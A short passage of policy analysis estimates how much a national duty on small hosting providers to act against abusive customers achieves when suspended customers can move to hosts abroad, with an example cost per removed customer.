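Customers can move much more easily than hosts. In the example, covering the small hosts removed 6,800 more abusive customers because suspended customers had nowhere else to go. If half of all suspended customers moved to hosts abroad, the full duty on small hosts would remove only 400 more worldwide, at $77,500 each. The rest would have moved abroad rather than to a small host at home.

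Some attackers want a server in the victim's country because the victim's filters may be more suspicious of foreign addresses. A national duty to report abuse would hinder them more than abusive customers who only need storage or GPUs, because those customers can move to a host almost anywhere.
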